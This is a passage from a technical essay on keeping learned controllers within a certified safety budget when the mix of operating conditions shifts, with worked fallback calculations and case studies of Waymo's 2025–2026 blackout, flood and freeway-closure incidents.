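where δ is a risk level the engineers choose, m is the number of such errors in the calibration data, and D is the total variation distance between the errors in calibration and those in operation. To guarantee a miss rate of 0.1%, they would need to record at least 999 errors even if D were zero. D counts in full. If fog becomes more common and changes the mix of errors by 5%, a limit of 10% becomes 15%. A change in the operational profile can therefore weaken the fallback as well as the controller that it protects.

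### Data-centre cooling

Falling back is much easier if the old way of running the system is still available. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes such a case, in which a learned system from DeepMind directly controlled the cooling in several Google data centres.

Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions would affect energy use. The system discarded low-confidence actions and chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use that met the safety constraints. The local control system checked that choice against its own constraints before carrying it out. DeepMind also kept the system within a narrower operating range than necessary, which reduced the possible savings.

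If the learned system violated a safety constraint, the plant switched automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could also switch from AI control back to the site's conventional rules at any time. Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency over the historical baseline rose from 12% to around 30%.

The conventional rules had cooled the buildings before, so the main drawback of going back to them was presumably higher electricity use. An operator can tolerate many false alarms when the fallback is this harmless, but a robotaxi in the middle of a dark junction has no such fallback.

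Gamble and Gao describe the safeguards but do not report how often the system violated a constraint or switched to the neutral state. They also planned to widen the operating range as the technology matured. Each step would take the controller into conditions for which its earlier record provides less evidence.

### The fallback belongs in the budget

A trip that ends in a fallback still has a safety cost. Suppose the robotaxi fleet's monitor recognises 90% of dark-signal trips and the fallback has an expected cost of 0.01 per trip. The other 10% of those trips keep the certified cost of 0.10. The expected cost of a dark-signal trip is then

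0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.019.

When dark signals occur on 2% of trips, they contribute 0.00038 to the fleet's expected cost. The other classes contribute 0.00189, so the total is about 0.0023, within the budget of 0.003. Without the fallback, the total would be 0.0039.

Now suppose too many cars need the fallback at once. They wait longer at junctions, and the cost of a fallback rises to 0.06. A dark-signal trip then costs 0.064 on average, and the total is 0.0032. The fallback still prevents harm, but not enough to keep the total within the budget.

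| Fallback at dark signals | Expected cost at 2% dark signals | The same, with false alarms on 1% of other trips | Largest share of dark signals within the budget, without false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0039 | – | 1.1% |
| Cost of 0.01 | 0.0023 | 0.0023 | 6.1% |
| Cost of 0.06 | 0.0032 | 0.0037 | 1.7% |

False alarms matter little while the fallback is safe. Once the fallback is overloaded, they cancel most of its benefit because they expose cars on ordinary trips to a cost of 0.06.

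Overload is likely because an event that makes dark signals common also makes fallbacks common. A monitor with these error rates triggers about 145 fallbacks in 10,000 trips on a day with the certified profile, and about 2,770 on a day when a power cut raises the share of dark signals to 30%. If each fallback needs a remote employee, a queue will form, as happened to Waymo's remote assistance during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025. Even if the fallback cost stayed at 0.01, the expected cost for the day with 30% dark signals would be about 0.007, more than twice the budget.

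The calculation also assumes that the trips the monitor misses are no more dangerous than the others. If all the hazardous dark-signal trips were among the missed 10%, the fallback would prevent none of them, and the total would be 0.0041, slightly worse than with no fallback.

The assessor needs evidence for the fallback as well as for the controller. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of a hazardous event is at most 0.01 per fallback takes about 300 independent fallbacks without such an event. Tests with one car at a time would not show what happens when hundreds stop at once.

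### Restricting the fleet

When the fallback is not enough, the operator can reduce the number of trips that need it. *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction* (Colwell, Phan and colleagues, 2018) describes how to restrict a vehicle's operation after a system failure. The vehicle keeps a version of its operational design domain in software and changes it to match its remaining capabilities. A car with a damaged sensor might then avoid certain conditions and continue its trip instead of stopping. Colwell also wrote a thesis on the concept, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, and implemented it on a research vehicle at the University of Waterloo.

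A fleet operator can use the same mechanism when nothing is broken. If dark signals have become too common, the operator can temporarily remove them from every car's ODD. Less drastic options are to plan routes around the affected junctions, or to accept only as many trips through them as the budget allows. Such a cap requires predicting which routes will meet a dark signal, because a car that reaches one unexpectedly has already used part of the cap. The most drastic option is to pause service in a district or throughout the city.

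Every restriction also changes the shares of the other classes. Suppose dark signals are at 2% and the operator pauses service in an outlying district that accounts for 4,000 of the day's 10,000 trips. The district has 150 of the 200 dark-signal trips and a proportionate share of the trips in rain, but no road works. Among the remaining 6,000 trips, dark signals fall to 0.8%, which is below the limit of 1.1%, but road works rise from 1.5% to 2.5%. The expected cost is 0.0031, which is still over the budget.

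The pause still cut the expected number of hazardous events that day from 39 to 19. The average stayed high because most of the cancelled trips were on clear roads. Conversely, if the operator did nothing about the dark signals and added about 4,400 clear-road trips, the fleet would be back within its budget, but the expected number of hazardous events would rise by four. A regulator who wants to rule this out needs a second limit, such as one on the total number of events or on the rate of events in each class.

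Detours can have a similar effect. A route that avoids a dark junction may pass through road works, so the operator should calculate the expected cost of the entire new mix of conditions before sending cars that way. Cancelling trips also creates risk that the fleet's budget does not include, because some passengers will drive themselves through the same junctions.

### False alarms and the return to normal service

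People may disable a fallback that activates too often. While the F-16 system was in development, one pilot predicted that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off, according to Hobbs and colleagues. The designers therefore had pilots fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. They used these flights to derive a rule that the system should intervene only in the last 1.5 seconds before recovery becomes impossible. Intervening this late avoids annoying pilots, but it requires an accurate prediction of the aircraft's path.

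Returning control too early can also make control switch back and forth between the learned controller and the backup, which engineers call chattering. Suppose a backup takes control 50 m from an obstacle, slows the car, and gives control back as soon as the car could stop in time again. The learned controller may then accelerate, and the backup has to brake again. Chattering wears out equipment and is unpleasant for passengers, and ASTM advises designers to prevent it.

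One remedy is hysteresis, which sets a stricter threshold for returning control to the learned controller than for switching to the backup. Another is a latch, which keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a completed manoeuvre or a person's approval. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module returns control when the system is safe and stable.

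The method of Sinha and colleagues does not allow a return to the learned controller after an alarm. In traditional Simplex designs, too, the backup stays in control forever, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). That paper's own design retrains the neural controller after it proposes an unsafe action and can then give it control again. The paper applies the design to systems including a rover that avoids obstacles and an artificial pancreas. Retraining is a drawback for a controller with a certified cost budget, because the retrained network is no longer the one that the assessor examined.

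A fleet can chatter as well. Suppose an operator bans its cars from junctions with dark signals when more than 1.1% of trips meet one, and lifts the ban when the share falls below that level. The ban reduces the recorded share to almost zero, even if half the city still has no power. The operator lifts it, the cars return to the dark junctions, and the alarm sounds again. A lower threshold for lifting the ban would not help, because the fleet cannot measure how common dark signals are while it avoids them. The operator needs information that does not depend on where the cars drive, such as outage reports from the electricity company or a count of the dark signals on the routes the cars would have taken.

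With such a count, the operator can test for a return to normal the same way it tests for a rise. If the share has fallen from 2% back to 0.5%, a likelihood-ratio test needs about 840 independent trips to reach a ratio of 1,000, compared with 540 to detect the original rise. The real wait would be much longer because power cuts affect many trips at once. Resuming normal operation too early can be risky for a fleet with little headroom, while resuming too late mainly wastes money and reduces service.

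### Certifying for the new profile

If the change is permanent, the operator needs a new certificate. The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), by the British vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA, separates approval of a vehicle type from approval of its deployment in an expected operating environment. Monitoring then tests the assumptions of the safety case and shows where a remedy is necessary. Under this division, a change in the mix of operating conditions would mainly affect the deployment approval, and the assessor could keep much of the evidence about the vehicle.

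The operator first has to estimate the new profile, and the trips that triggered the alarm are a poor basis for that estimate. An alarm tends to sound just after an unusually large number of dark signals, so the share of dark signals recorded by then is too high on average. Trips recorded after the alarm avoid this bias, as long as no restriction keeps the cars away from dark signals. A range of shares that is valid at all times, like those Lindon and Malek calculate, also avoids it.

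Redrawing the operational design domain (ODD) from new recordings, as in the method of Christensen and colleagues, would not be enough, because the resulting region doesn't show how often each condition occurs. However, the method also keeps a separate count of visits to each condition, which an operator could use to estimate each condition's new share.

The next step depends on why the old certificate failed. If the class costs are well known, further testing won't lower the fleet's expected cost, which in the robotaxi table is 0.0039 at 2% dark signals. The operator then has to improve the controller, add a fallback or restrict service. A new controller may behave differently in the other classes, so the operator would have to check their costs again.

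If the only problem is too little evidence, more tests can be enough. Suppose the certificate rests only on 1,000 clean trips, meaning trips without a hazardous event, in the certified proportions, and five of them passed through dark signals. If dark-signal trips now make up 2% of the total, the simplified upper bound from Bishop and Povyakalo's analysis is 3 × 0.02/5, or 0.012. Another 15 clean tests at dark signals bring it back to 0.003. The maintenance strategy of Haensel and colleagues works this way. However, the added tests may not all be clean. If the true probability of a hazardous event on a dark-signal trip is 0.10, there is a 79% chance of at least one in 15 trips.

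A certificate can state in advance which changes will end it. Hsu and colleagues propose this for their AI agents in a working draft from September 2026. Each agent's reliability profile has an expiry date and a machine-readable list of changes that make it void or require partial retesting. Changes that normally void it include:

- use in a new ODD
- permission for actions with more serious consequences
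- removal of a critical safeguard
- new access rights
- new ways for several agents to delegate tasks to one another
- a change to the model or its surrounding software that could alter the tested behaviour

They also mention a stricter alternative, in which the profile lapses after a fixed number of days unless someone confirms it with fresh information.

Nearly all of these are changes that somebody decides to make, so the institution can catch them at approval. The list does not mention scenario-mix drift, a change in how often an agent meets each kind of case, which can happen without anyone deciding on it. For example, an agent that handles fraud alerts could keep the same model, permissions and ODD while difficult alerts became four times as common.

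A robotaxi certificate could cover this by adding a condition that it lapses when Σ q_k c_k exceeds 0.003 over a stated period, with the cost of fallbacks included in each c_k. The operator could then accept any mix below that limit without applying for a new certificate. For example, with a fallback that costs 0.01 and no false alarms, dark signals could rise to 6.1% of trips if they replaced clear-road trips. This would work only if the fallback still cost 0.01 when many cars needed it at once.

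## What have robotaxi fleets shown about sudden changes in conditions?

Between December 2025 and November 2026, a power cut, floods and closed freeway lanes each led Waymo to take its driverless cars off some or all of the roads they served. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company runs driverless rides in 15 US metropolitan areas. Outsiders can tell what kind of change the cars faced, what warning there was, and who responded. However, no certified scenario profile or cost budget per trip appears to be public for the fleet, so they can't check whether any of these events put it over a budget.

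### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark and mobile networks failed, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's account of the day. Occasionally a car also requests confirmation of its choice from a remote employee before it moves. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was new, and considered them effective in smaller outages.

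The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the city's supervisors at a March 2026 hearing that the cars had few problems at first, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Towards evening, more and more cars sent requests for confirmation, and the remote employees fell behind. Cars waiting at junctions for a reply added to the congestion.

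Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency management department, told the same hearing that problems with the cars had begun almost immediately. Her department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold.

Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and the company's data show 1,593 stoppages there. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that this count includes only stops of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stoppages, and some cars stopped more than once. Even if every stoppage happened at a dark signal, the cars crossed more than four signals per stoppage.

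According to SFCTA, someone had to retrieve a car manually in at least 63 cases. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. A safety cost that records only collisions would be zero for all of these events, so a cost monitor based on it would not have reacted to them.

Waymo eventually paused service in the area, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. It did not pause at once because its protocol is to let passengers finish their trips. It decided to suspend service around the time it became clear that the electricity company, PG&E, had been too optimistic about restoring power. The decision may not have been Waymo's alone, since the mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had called a Waymo chief executive that day and asked for the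 cars to be removed immediately (The San Francisco Standard, 2025).

### Why remote assistance fell behind

The blackout was mainly a case of scenario-mix drift. Waymo knew about dark signals, had written a rule for them and had seen the rule work, so an out-of-distribution detector probably would not have raised an alarm. On 20 December, many more cars than usual met dark signals on the same day. These encounters were also far from independent, because a single fire had caused them all.

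Waymo had sized its remote assistance for rare use. It has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Waymo acknowledges that its confirmation checks, in which remote assistants confirm a car's decision, date from its early deployment and no longer matched the size of the fleet.

Such an arrangement can fail quickly. Suppose 20 assistants are available and each check takes two minutes, so they can answer ten requests a minute. At five requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At twelve a minute, the backlog grows by two cars a minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting and a new one waits about 12 minutes. If congestion makes the junctions harder to judge and each check takes three minutes, the assistants can answer fewer than seven requests a minute. After an hour at twelve requests a minute, 320 cars are waiting and a new one waits 48 minutes.

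The waiting cars also block the junctions for everyone else, including other robotaxis. Each encounter with a dark signal can therefore cause more disruption as the number of encounters rises, as in the earlier calculation of an overloaded fallback.

According to Waymo, the congestion also forced police to direct traffic by hand at some junctions. An officer's signals override the rule for a four-way stop, so this change counts as within-class drift unless hand-directed junctions are a separate class. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its fleet because the cars could fail to stay stopped for police hand signals. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, points out that officers commonly direct traffic during outages.

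### Criticism and changes

Axios remarked that failed traffic lights should be routine for a self-driving car. Philip Koopman, who co-wrote the definition of a safety performance indicator that UL 4600 adopted, called the event an "operational management failure" in an interview with Fortune (2025). He didn't think the cars' software had failed.

Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an analysis published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, considers three possible causes and labels them as speculation:

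- The outage cut the wireless link between the cars and the remote assistants.
- The assistants answered, but the cars rejected their proposals as unsafe.
- Waymo managed the queue of requests badly, which made the delays longer than the shortage of staff alone would have done.

Waymo's account of a backlog fits the third explanation best. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which assistants answered them mattered. If the car at the front of a jam is last in the queue, answering the cars behind it first won't get them moving. Assistants who treat each car as a separate case may miss this.

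Smith also objects to how loosely the industry uses the term "minimal risk condition", and wants the standard that defines the levels of driving automation to set minimum requirements for it. At level 4, a vehicle must be able to reach such a condition without human help, while at level 3 it may rely on a person to take over. In Smith's view, a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not.

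City officials mainly criticised the burden on their own staff. Carroll said that first responders had become "a default roadside assistance" for the cars, and Waymo agreed that it relied on them too much. Officials also had trouble getting information. At a state conference in January, Waymo admitted to a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo withheld the number of stoppages as a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded the company for this, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

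Waymo has since changed its software so that it can tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, and Jain said at the hearing that cars therefore no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark signals. This removes most of the load on the assistants, but it also removes a safeguard. Whether crossings become riskier depends on how often the assistants used to correct a car, and Waymo's account doesn't include that figure. The message also has to reach the cars, which may be difficult if the outage takes down mobile networks. Waymo has also added a system for prioritizing operational problems and more training for emergency hotline staff.

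State regulators have asked about the problem but have not published a finding on its cause. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's passenger safety plan for a larger service area. Commission staff had first asked how the company protects riders during major disruptions, and Waymo described its response teams, operational measures and messages to riders. San Diego's transit agency had protested that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the blackout as an example. The staff replied that safe operation on public roads was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

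New California DMV rules would apply in another blackout. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The rules also set standards for remote staff and require companies to report more data, as Sierra Daily News reported. An order to avoid an area is a fallback that officials can use even if the company hasn't noticed the problem.

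### Flooded streets

In the first flood case, the car recognised the hazard but did not stop, so better detection alone would not have helped. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and drove on, according to Waymo's description in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

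On the same day, Waymo narrowed the system's "approved scope of operation" to exclude more conditions with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. It did this with weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The restrictions were a temporary remedy, and Waymo was still developing a final one when it filed the report in May. In effect, Waymo applied Colwell and colleagues' runtime restriction to a whole fleet.

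Waymo tracked the forecast for the storm of 18 November 2026 and reduced its San Francisco fleet in advance, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in a register based on press reports. Even so, one car blocked traffic at the flooded corner of Oak and Cole Streets, and another became disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. Waymo paused service throughout the Bay Area at about 11 a.m., and service was still paused at 3 p.m.

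*Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes water spouting from manhole covers and flooding two lanes. A Waymo stopped in front of the water, in one of the few lanes still open to other vehicles. It avoided the danger that the car in April had faced by driving on, but it obstructed traffic. A fallback for floods therefore also has to include a suitable place to stop.

Reducing the fleet limits the total harm but not the expected harm per trip, because each remaining trip is as likely as before to meet a flooded street. To lower that probability, the operator has to keep cars away from places that may flood. This is difficult because a forecast of heavy rain for a city doesn't show which manholes will overflow.

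Before the next storm, Mayor Lurie announced that Waymo had agreed to pause service in San Francisco ahead of heavy rain and unusually high tides (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). The pause began at 4 a.m. on 23 November and had no fixed end (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). A full pause prevents cars from stalling in traffic, but it also cancels trips on streets that stay dry.

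### Closed freeway lanes

Closed lanes are a normal part of freeway driving, and Waymo's trouble with them lay mainly in how its cars behaved there. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), also filed by Waymo, describes 13 events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones planned in advance. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. They either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards.

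The 13 events took place on only three days, probably because one closure can catch every car that takes the same route. Like trips in the same power cut, they may provide little more evidence than three independent events would. But the clustering also means that a warning after the first car enters a closure could keep the others out.

Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving after the April events, and again on 19 May. On 8 June, the Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. New software improved recognition of construction zones, gave them priority over other hazards and made the cars slow down if they might be in one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June. The recall report lists these changes but includes no test results.

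The problem returned in the autumn. Waymo counted eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). These counts don't show whether the June update had helped, because the recalls by November covered about 18% more cars than the flood recall had in the spring. An outsider would also need to know how many closures the cars had passed correctly.

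The three cars on 9 November entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. A day later, another car tried to overtake police who were conducting a traffic break on Interstate 280, and it briefly drove onto the shoulder. In a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them.

On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways because of an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the DMV cited Waymo cars repeatedly entering construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that the state's restriction will remain until the company corrects the problems.

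Waymo announced two recalls on 20 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions with manual traffic control, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers reports that each recall covers 4,488 vehicles. A report cited in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* gives 3,871, which is the figure from the June recall. Waymo had fixed the problem with hand signals before it filed. As of 30 November, it was still working on a remedy for closed lanes and keeping its cars off freeways.

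Like any restriction, the freeway suspension also changes the mix of trips, so safety figures that include freeway trips may no longer describe the current service.

### Warnings and decisions

| Response | Signal available beforehand | What triggered the response | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service pause, 20 December 2025 | Hours of dark signals and rising requests | Congestion and slow restoration of power | Waymo, possibly at the mayor's request |
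| Flood restrictions, 20 April 2026 | Weather data | One car in flood water | Waymo |
| Freeway restrictions, April and May | Construction plans in Phoenix; earlier incidents by May | Cars in construction zones | Waymo's Field Safety Committee |
| Freeway ban, 11 November | Eight incidents since 1 October | Three more incidents and the traffic break | California's DMV, then Waymo elsewhere |
| Service pause, 18 November | Storm forecast | Flooding, with cars already stuck | Waymo |
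| Service pause, 23 November | Storm forecast | The forecast | Waymo, in agreement with the city |

Only the last response came before an incident. Both November storms were forecast, but Waymo set a lower threshold for a full pause the second time, after a smaller fleet had not been enough in the first storm.

Nobody could have forecast the substation fire, but Waymo could have measured the rate of requests to its assistants each minute that afternoon. An operator can decide in advance to stop accepting new trips in an area once that rate approaches what its assistants can handle. This rule doesn't require estimating class costs, and it would let passengers finish trips already under way.

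A car can avoid a closure for planned construction if the operator has the schedule. Waymo's June remedy included measures to better identify planned construction zones. A traffic break is not on any schedule, so the car has to recognise it on the road or another vehicle has to report it.

Stuck cars, incidents, complaints and weather forecasts triggered the responses described in the published accounts. None of the accounts mentions a comparison of scenario frequencies with a certified profile as a trigger.

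### Waymo's crash record

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. A company representative told the March hearing that crashes causing serious injury or worse were 88% less frequent in San Francisco. Waymo also reported that the closed-lane incidents of October and November involved no collisions or injuries. If the comparison with human drivers is sound, serious injuries would probably have been more common had humans driven the same miles.

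But these figures are averages over all conditions, and they leave out blocked ambulances and fire engines, because an obstruction is not a crash.

Human drivers also had to cope with thousands of dark signals during the blackout, and Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the outage itself. To assess the robotaxis' part in it, one would have to compare how often 800 robotaxis and 800 ordinary cars blocked a junction that day, and for how long. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.
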